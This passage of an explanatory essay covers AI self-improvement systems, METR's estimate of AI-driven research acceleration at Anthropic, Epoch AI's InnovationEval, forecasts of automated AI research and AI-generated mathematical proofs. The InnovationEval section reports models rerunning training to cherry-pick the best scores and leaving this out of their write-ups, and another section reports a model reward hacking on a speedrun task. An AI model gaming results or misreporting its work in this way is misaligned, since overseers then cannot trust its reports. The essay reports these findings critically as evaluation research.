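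*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a curriculum, which controls the order of the training tasks, can take a model beyond its original abilities. On very hard programming problems, where 64 attempts by the original model had less than a 3% chance of including a solution, SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to have the same chance of finding one. This doesn't prove that the solutions were out of the original model's reach, since it might have found them with enough attempts.

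An answer that a model would eventually produce may have little practical value. A model that needs a million attempts to find a proof can't really do mathematics, even if the proof was always a possible output. The objection matters more for recursive self-improvement. If each round of training only concentrates on what the model could already do, the rounds will stop helping once it does those things reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* suggests a way past this limit, since it found that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, but someone must already have built the stronger model.

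### What people still supplied

| System | Task | Verifier | When to stop | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL (passages) | Passages to learn | Questions and answers written by people | After two rounds | 30–45 seconds to assess each list |
| Absolute Zero | Three kinds of puzzle and a starter program | Python and the reward formulas | After a set number of steps | 384 tasks in each step |
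| SDPO (science questions) | Questions | Known correct answers | After about five hours of training | One machine with four AI chips |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Programming benchmarks | The benchmarks' own tests | After 80 new agents | About two weeks, plus large fees for using the model |
| *Hyperagents* | Programming, paper reviews, robot rewards and grading | Software tests, human decisions and grades, and a robot simulator | After 50 to 100 rounds | Access to commercial models |
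| AlphaEvolve (matrix bound) | A problem and a first program | A scoring program and an exact check | When the researchers ended the search | About five hours on one AI chip to test each program |

People contributed to every part of every system, so none improved entirely without human help. Few people would meet that standard either. Absolute Zero had also shown by May 2025 that people don't have to write the training questions.

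Liu and van der Schaar offer a better way to draw the line. They use "metacognition" for the part of learning in which an agent assesses its own abilities, plans what and how to learn, and judges whether the plan is working. Metacognition is extrinsic if people have fixed these decisions in advance and intrinsic if the agent makes them as it learns, regardless of who built the agent.

Liu and van der Schaar give the example of an athlete who takes up a new sport. She notices that she has stamina but poor agility, plans her drills accordingly, and gets a coach when practising alone stops helping. An agent with a fixed routine would keep doing the same drills. They expect such a routine to fail when the tasks change or the agent outgrows it, and then people have to redesign it.

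Each system meets only part of this standard. Absolute Zero chooses what to practise but not how to learn from it, while in the puzzle experiment SEAL chose only how to learn. The agents in *Hyperagents* can rewrite how they plan their improvements, but in the main experiments they couldn't change the tests or the rule for selecting parents. The original Darwin Gödel Machine's failure on paper reviews illustrates this limitation, because its fixed instructions were about programming and people had to rewrite them.

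A more convincing test would give a system several unfamiliar kinds of work, one after another, and forbid people to adjust the loop between tasks. It would also measure the improvement in each generation to show whether the gains were growing or shrinking. None of these systems has passed such a test.

Liu and van der Schaar favour sharing these decisions between people and agents, for example by having people set the goals and limits while the agent manages its own learning. An agent left entirely to itself, they argue, might get stuck in a useless routine or drift away from what people value. If developers follow their advice, people will still appear in tables like the one above even when models could manage without them.

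## Testing whether AI can do the research that improves AI

SEAL changed its own weights and the Darwin Gödel Machine changed its own code, but a company that wants a better model mostly needs research. Somebody has to think of a new training method, write the code, run experiments on expensive chips and work out what the results mean. AI companies now give much of this work to their existing models, and this has become the main way AI improves AI. The research improves the next model and leaves the one doing the work unchanged.

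OpenAI explicitly aims to automate AI research. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents already do three days' work for every day its human researchers do, though a day of agent work isn't necessarily worth as much as a day of human work.

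AI agents could make a company's research several times faster even if they fail every test of independent research. Suppose a project takes a researcher ten hours, nine for writing code and running experiments and one for deciding what to try. If agents can do the nine hours' work in half an hour, the project takes an hour and a half, and she finishes projects more than six times as fast. But if the agents can't decide what to try, they can't do the project without her.

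### An attempt to rediscover a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether a model can do research without a human researcher. The model must invent a training method about as good as a recently published one it has never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI chose SDPO as the method to match, which, as described earlier, trains a model on feedback about its own mistakes.

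GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one AI chip for 125 days. They had no internet access, so they couldn't look up the answer. Each had to come up with ideas, write code, run experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. The agents started from a strong existing method, and their score was the share of SDPO's improvement over it that they matched. For example, if the existing method scored 40 and SDPO scored 50, a new method that scored 45 would get 50%.

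On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but Sol's method made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar running times and counted only the changes the task allowed, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to. In the full report, which has the same title, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as a failure.

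Both models made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Because training is partly random, this can make a useless method look good. If scores typically vary by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. The written reasoning from both models showed awareness of this problem. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

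The write-ups also barely acknowledged the earlier work behind the new mechanisms, and described the mechanisms in detail although they had little effect. Owen and Bye aren't sure how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, somebody has to check everything such an agent reports, which uses up some of the time it saves.

By the time Epoch AI finished the study, newer models had come out whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these models matched the paper's score, so they had trouble making a known idea work as well as coming up with it.

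The standard was high, because published papers mostly describe the ideas that worked. Many human researchers with the same budget would probably have failed to invent anything as good as SDPO. InnovationEval also covers only one method so far. Still, Sol's result agrees with an earlier finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to R&D World, METR concluded in June that Sol did not make fully automated AI research possible.

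Agents do better when someone has already decided what to improve. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, three models tried to reduce the time needed to train a small image-recognition network to 94% accuracy. Fable 5 improved on the record of 1.98 seconds on one chip, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't. Fable 5 was also the best at specification gaming, also called reward hacking. An agent can check its progress after every attempt by measuring training time and accuracy, but these measurements don't help it decide which problem is worth working on.

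Kirgis and colleagues gave agents a more open task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), which *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) summarises. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents had six days, a computer with AI chips and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer those questions. The researchers who wrote the papers judged the results as they would a conference submission.

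The judges rejected both papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help but had made no real progress on the research questions. They misjudged what a publishable result looks like, were slow to abandon approaches that weren't working, kept poor track of their resources and drifted away from their instructions. When they found a flaw in a study's design, they responded unimaginatively. The judges had written rival papers on the same questions, which may have made them harsh, and two papers are a very small sample, but neither score was close to the threshold for acceptance.

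### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

To measure how much AI speeds people up, you could randomly choose which tasks they may use it for. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a larger trial that METR started that August gave unreliable results. More and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helped these developers most, so the trial would have underestimated the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't properly time people who ran several agents at once.

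METR then studied Anthropic from the inside, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of roughly two and a half METR employees worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

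The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Two possible explanations are that the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were and that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR judges overall that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because a benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has become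 better at choosing research questions.

The data could also show a single jump instead of lasting acceleration. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger kind of model, in the spring, and a larger model may be better even if research hasn't sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this could explain the public models alone, but points out that it doesn't fit the unreleased models in METR's data. A reader who replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) thought they fit a jump followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before Mythos. If so, the 1.9 figure partly reflects a jump that won't happen every year.

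METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other causes contributed in late 2025. This estimate is the weakest part of the public case. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for it. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other possible explanations for Anthropic's rise, including chance, catching up with competitors and more computing power for training.

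Better evidence may exist. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for the cause. METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its staff nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it all together.

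### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains the threshold in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the cause is plausibly AI automating research rather than extra computing power or other resources.

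METR (2026) had already questioned how Anthropic assessed this in May, when it reviewed the company's February risk report and decided that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of staff, and METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

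In its August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read a private version, which was less certain. The private version's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

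METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning, so models can cross it before the risk of catastrophe is high.

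By the time the review came out on 5 November, Anthropic had told potential investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this, since expecting a doubling is enough. Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast and doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement.

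### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, and Cotra estimates by how much.

A company can make a model more capable by training it with more computing power or by finding algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose that in a normal year better algorithms improve models as much as two doublings of computing power would, and bigger training runs add one more doubling, for a total of three. Twice as much progress would take six. If training runs keep growing as before, they still add only one, so better algorithms have to add five instead of two, which means algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this speedup.

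Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as people, and experiments also need computing power. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which in a standard economic formula gives

research progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling research progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra's estimate of roughly 4 to 9 times comes from these two figures.

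Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so it takes ever more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra therefore thinks the speed-up today may have to be about tenfold, as if every researcher at Anthropic had ten working days for each day that passed outside. Having ten times as many staff would not be equivalent, because they would get in each other's way.

Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits surprisingly well. But METR had already criticised the company's staff survey as weak evidence, and informal reports are weaker still. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responded to an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, saying AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast.

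### Testing the assumptions

The result depends heavily on the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms and on how much labour matters in research compared with experiment compute. If algorithms supply a share *s* of progress, they have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. The table shows how much labour that takes.

| Share of progress from algorithms | Algorithms must improve | Labour needed if it counts for a half | Labour needed if it counts for a third |
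|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times as fast | 9 times | 27 times |
| 67% | 2.5 times as fast | 6.3 times | 15.6 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times as fast | 4.5 times | 9.4 times |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. That points towards the bottom row, where the speed-up is smaller. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which points towards the right-hand column, where the speed-up is bigger. With 90% in the first column and a third in the last, the speed-up is 9.4 times, close to Cotra's 10, though for different reasons.

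It isn't clear that anyone knows how much AI progress comes from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates of algorithmic progress nearly tenfold. Much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Some may also come from a few changes that help more as training runs get bigger, which would make it hard to separate the effect of algorithms from that of computing power.

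Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If algorithms supply 90% of normal progress and labour counts for a half, that speedup takes only about 3 times as much labour.

AI's share may be smaller than 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for experiments, since their ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested. The article uses a formula in which labour counts for 55% and experiment compute for 45%. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, and some of that may have nothing to do with AI. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. This is a good objection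 to the 80% figure, although it depends partly on how much Anthropic's experiment compute grew.

A tenfold speed-up is also doubtful because writing code is only part of research. If a researcher spends half her time on code and AI makes that part instantaneous, she still has to do the other half, so she works at most twice as fast. To work ten times as fast, she would need AI to help just as much with reading, thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues.

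Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If code and other work matter equally, and the amount of other work stayed the same, the formula above gives √8, or about 2.8 times the research output. AI-written code is often longer than it needs to be, and people produce some of it only because doing so now takes little effort. If half of the code is useless, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output only doubles.

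The code figures therefore support a speed-up of about 2 or 3 times, in line with the low estimate above. Cotra's estimate of 10 times could be right if AI now helps a great deal with the other half of the work, or if things have changed a lot since June, but the public evidence doesn't show either.

### Why a model can fail alone and still speed up a company

Owen and Bye concluded in October that AI was far from automating AI research. A month later, METR concluded that AI had probably caused most of a doubling in speed at Anthropic. Both findings can be true because InnovationEval removed people from the process, while METR studied a company where people work with AI. Sol and Fable 5 failed largely because they couldn't find a good idea, get it to work or report honestly what had happened. At Anthropic, a researcher can supply the idea, notice that an experiment has gone wrong and reject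 an inflated result.

The two studies also looked at different models. Sol and Fable 5 were already a generation old when the InnovationEval results came out, while METR's data included models that Anthropic had not released. A company can also make progress by cleaning its data, fixing bugs and running many small experiments, without inventing a new method like SDPO every month. Agents are much better at these tasks than at inventing methods. If Epoch AI is right that better data explains much of the progress in algorithms, agents could be speeding up a large part of the work without being inventive.

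According to OpenAI data reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the company's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve checking on a training run and complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They fail at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a trained model.

An agent that fails more than half the time can still save a lot of work. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours by hand, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. With a success rate of 46%, the agent saves her an average of 83 minutes of manual work, or about an hour after subtracting the 20 minutes. If checking is harder and the 20 minutes become two hours, she would be better off doing the task herself. Inflated write-ups like those in InnovationEval make results harder to check, so they matter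 even to a company that always supervises its agents.

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. A better model might take over some of these jobs, but people might want to keep others for themselves, such as deciding whether to release the model's successor, even if the model could do them well. So human involvement at these companies doesn't by itself show that models are incapable. The tests in which agents had to choose for themselves and chose badly are better evidence that they are.

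### Forecasts of automated AI research

How soon AI takes over the remaining jobs depends partly on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose each generation of models doubles the speed of research, and the next generation takes six months to build. If improvements stay equally hard to find, the generation after that takes three months, then one and a half, and so on, so all future generations arrive within a year. But if each improvement is twice as hard to find as the one before, the faster research only offsets the added difficulty, and every generation takes six months.

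Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation with compounding leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, updated its forecasts in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* gives the group's unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research there is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is only slightly later.

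The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra and Todd both rely on data from Anthropic, and the AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. If METR is wrong about the cause of the acceleration, several of the forecasts will also be wrong. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

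Forecasters have also been too cautious. Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli borrows, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Last year's expectations are therefore a poor basis for dismissing the new forecasts.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the best case for later dates. Naam compared the length of the tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends predict for the same models. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap had grown since June. Real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, which need clear answers so that a computer can mark them. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two.

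InnovationEval could help settle whether AI can do the research that improves AI. Epoch AI plans to expand it and run it again, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models would have done a year ago. A model that matched several new papers it had never seen, and described its own results honestly, would have done what Sol and Fable 5 couldn't. METR's approach could never show this, because Anthropic's researchers would still be involved no matter how fast its research became.

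## Testing whether a model can produce new ideas

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The same month, OpenAI released AI-generated proofs for hundreds of open mathematical problems, some of which specialists had worked on for decades. Both results bear on whether models can think independently, in the sense of producing something new.

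Producing new ideas is different from having independent judgement. A student may think of a clever proof but give it up as soon as the teacher frowns, and a juror can hold out for days without having an original thought. A test of originality measures only whether an idea is new and whether it is any good. Novelty alone is not enough, because a random string of letters is almost certainly new.

"New" is ambiguous too. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that nobody has had before. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the ARC games was probably new in the first sense, but people who say that models can't originate anything usually mean that they can't produce ideas of the second kind.

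### From Lovelace to stochastic parrots

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was right about that machine, since somebody would have had to punch instructions for every calculation into cards. She also thought it might compose elaborate music if people could express the rules of harmony in a suitable form. Presumably she would have credited any originality in the music to whoever worked out the rules.

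Alan Turing replied in his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't simply grow from what they were taught or follow from well-known principles. He then considered another version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He said machines often surprised him because he did his own calculations hastily and got them wrong. He thought people wrongly assumed that anyone who knows the rules immediately knows everything that follows from them.

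Surprise is a low standard, since even a weather forecast can surprise us, and models easily meet it. The Unitary Synthesis Problem asks whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation efficiently if it could consult the right source of yes-or-no answers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin and one of the two people who posed the problem, reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI's model proved that the answer is yes, the opposite of what most specialists expected.

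Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a stricter standard in 2001, the Lovelace Test. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, so that the result isn't a hardware fluke, and its designers can't explain how it did so from its design and stored knowledge. This was hard for the story-writing programs of the time, because their designers had written the building blocks of the plots themselves. The test works badly for language models because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Almost every output passes if the designers must trace how billions of weights produced a limerick, which nobody can do, but almost none passes if they only have to say that the model trained on thousands of limericks.

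Mark Riedl's 2014 version of the Lovelace Test drops the requirement that the machine's designers be unable to explain how it produced its output. Instead, a judge sets a creative task with unusual conditions, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with a talking cat. A chatbot can write that story in seconds, but the story may not be original.

The best-known modern form of the objection comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper is mostly about other problems, such as prejudice in the training text and the environmental impact of large models. But it also describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how often they go together, without any reference to meaning. On this view, the output makes sense to us because we are used to looking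 for a speaker's intention and supply one ourselves.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes an argument about meaning, in which a model could write an entirely new sentence and still not mean anything by it. A correct proof of an open problem is therefore strong evidence against the popular idea that a "stochastic parrot" only repeats what it has read, but weaker evidence against the paper. Bender, Gebru and colleagues could reply that the symbols in the proof mean something to mathematicians and nothing to the model. The paper also described models that had mainly learned to predict text, before developers trained them at scale on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

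### A new code for the Unique Games Conjecture

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result the company released on 6 October took its internal model, on average, the computing power of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026) in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The model attempted about 4,000 problems and solved roughly a tenth of them.

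One of these was the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. It concerns problems such as solving a long list of equations like x₁ − x₂ = 3, where every unknown is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the arithmetic wraps around like a clock, so that 2 − 5 = 8. Once you know x₂, you can work out x₁. If some set of values satisfies every equation, you can find one by guessing one unknown in each connected group of equations and working out the others from it, which takes at most 11 guesses per group.

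Now suppose that the best possible values satisfy only 99% of the equations. One bad equation early in the chain can make every value after it wrong, and you don't know which equations are bad. According to the conjecture, if the range of numbers is large enough, even finding values that satisfy 1% of the equations is NP-hard. This means a fast method for doing so would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none. If the conjecture is true, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is also NP-hard for many scheduling and grouping problems.

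Proofs in this area usually start from a problem already known to be hard and encode each possible answer as a long string of bits. A test then reads a few positions to check whether the string is a valid encoding. For Unique Games, the test can read only two positions, and the value at one must determine the right value at the other.

The standard encoding, called the long code, has a suitable test but is enormous. A three-bit message takes 256 bits, and the number of bits needed for a ten-bit message has more than 300 digits. The Hadamard code is far shorter. For every possible selection of the message's bits, it records whether the selection contains an odd or even number of 1s, which takes 8 bits for a three-bit message and 1,024 for a ten-bit one. But its usual test reads three positions, which is one too many.

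Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the same university, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. She described the innovation in the AI proof as "Hadamard with a noise test" in a talk abstract that Aaronson (2026) reproduced in *Podcast about the Topic*. A noise test compares positions that differ by a small random change. She also singled out a quadratic formula that behaves like a linear one, and a trick with harmonic numbers (sums such as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3), as interesting in their own right.

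On the night of the release, she told her husband, Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" by a crazy recursive construction, and that the code was neither the long code nor a known shorter one. She also thought that the paper was impossible to read without AI help, that many citations were irrelevant, and that a more natural proof might exist. By the time of the abstract, she had studied the proof for about three weeks with Khot, two other leading experts and Astra.

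Moshkovitz's verdict is good evidence because she knew which codes people had already tried, and she had no reason to overpraise a system that had reached her main goal before she did. Aaronson relayed her verdict on the code, so his post doesn't count as a second opinion. He did give his own opinion of another result in the release, a way to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices in about *n*^(9/4) steps, writing that it used a completely different approach from the one behind earlier records.

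People supplied much of what the Unique Games proof needed. Khot had posed the conjecture, and other researchers had spent two decades developing ways to turn codes into hardness proofs. Some were also inventing new codes. Dor Minzer, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, first heard rumours of OpenAI's proof on 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). He and two doctoral students had already used a new code of their own to prove a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture. They put their 95-page manuscript online three days later, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Minzer had worked on related questions for seven years. The AI result is stronger, but the two teams' work shows that people could also devise new codes.

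The same release contained a proof that L = BPL. L is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, roughly enough to track a few positions in the input. BPL is the class it can solve with the same memory if it may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. The proof shows that flipping coins doesn't let the computer solve any more problems. Aaronson wrote that nobody had seriously doubted this, although a group of researchers had concentrated on proving it. The result was therefore expected, and any original idea has to be in the method.

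### How much the other proofs owe to people

The first AI proof that impressed many mathematicians came in May 2026. It concerned how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can make five such pairs when arranged as two equilateral triangles sharing a side. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements with more pairs than Erdős conjectured was possible, using tools from algebraic number theory, a part of mathematics distant from the problem.

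The Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote, in commentary OpenAI had asked for, that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported. So the model produced the idea of using number theory but didn't develop it fully.

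By August, Gowers had written that the most notable results by language models had tended to be examples or counterexamples (quoted in *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem*, 2026). Finding an example often means searching through possibilities, and a computer can try far more of them than a person can. The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, also from August, partly fit this pattern. They include the first construction of a "non-sofic" group, which is an example, but also new limits on how densely spheres can fill space, which apply to every possible arrangement.

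The September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, is another example. The question, open for roughly 90 years, was whether a smooth flow can break down, with some tiny part of the fluid moving infinitely fast after a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof that it can. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, at a cost of several million dollars, and another model took 17 hours to put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

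The strategy came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built breakdowns by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows in a cascade, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains. In their version, the outside force that pushes the fluid was too rough to meet the official conditions, but the agents found a cascade with a smooth force. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

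Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were also close. They had used several AI models to solve related problems, and rumours about their progress prompted OpenAI to try. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have benefited from that work, but the parties gave different accounts. If a third mathematician had completed Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's strategy, colleagues would have credited that person with an original step and the two of them with the main idea, and it seems fair to divide the credit the same way here.

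Gowers's pattern stopped holding in the autumn. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros of a certain function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, lie on a single line. It covers infinitely many zeros, so no example can prove it. On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof that he had produced with Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for checking proofs, and also covers a broader version of the hypothesis.

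Several independent checks of the code succeeded, but nobody has produced a version of the proof that people can follow. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt exceeded 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proof must contain something that mathematicians had missed for 167 years, which could be a deep new concept or an enormous number of fairly ordinary steps that nobody had the patience to try.

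Yates compares the result to Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which commentators at first took for a mistake. But Go players could soon explain why Move 37 was good. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the Lean code isn't really one. Most people will think it is enough that the code settles the question. Their objection does matter for judging originality, though, because nobody can recognise a new idea in a proof that nobody can read.

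People had posed all of these problems beforehand. In November an AI also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which rules out a certain kind of quantum speed-up. Aaronson and Ambainis had asked the question in 2009 and also guessed the answer, as Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. None of these proofs tests whether a model can choose a question worth asking, which is a separate ability.

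### Research ideas outside mathematics

Most fields have no equivalent of Lean, so researchers have to ask experts to judge ideas. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto did this on a large scale in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one research proposal each, and had a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same topics. Software rewrote all the proposals in one style so that the wording wouldn't reveal who wrote them. Then 79 specialists scored the proposals without knowing which came from the system.

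On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the specialists' ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68. The AI's ideas averaged 5.34 overall when a person picked out the best ones.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human specialists. Most of them thought of their idea after joining the study, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their recent ideas. A researcher with a very good idea is unlikely to sell it for $300. The reviewers also often disagreed, which is normal for peer review but makes small differences hard to interpret.

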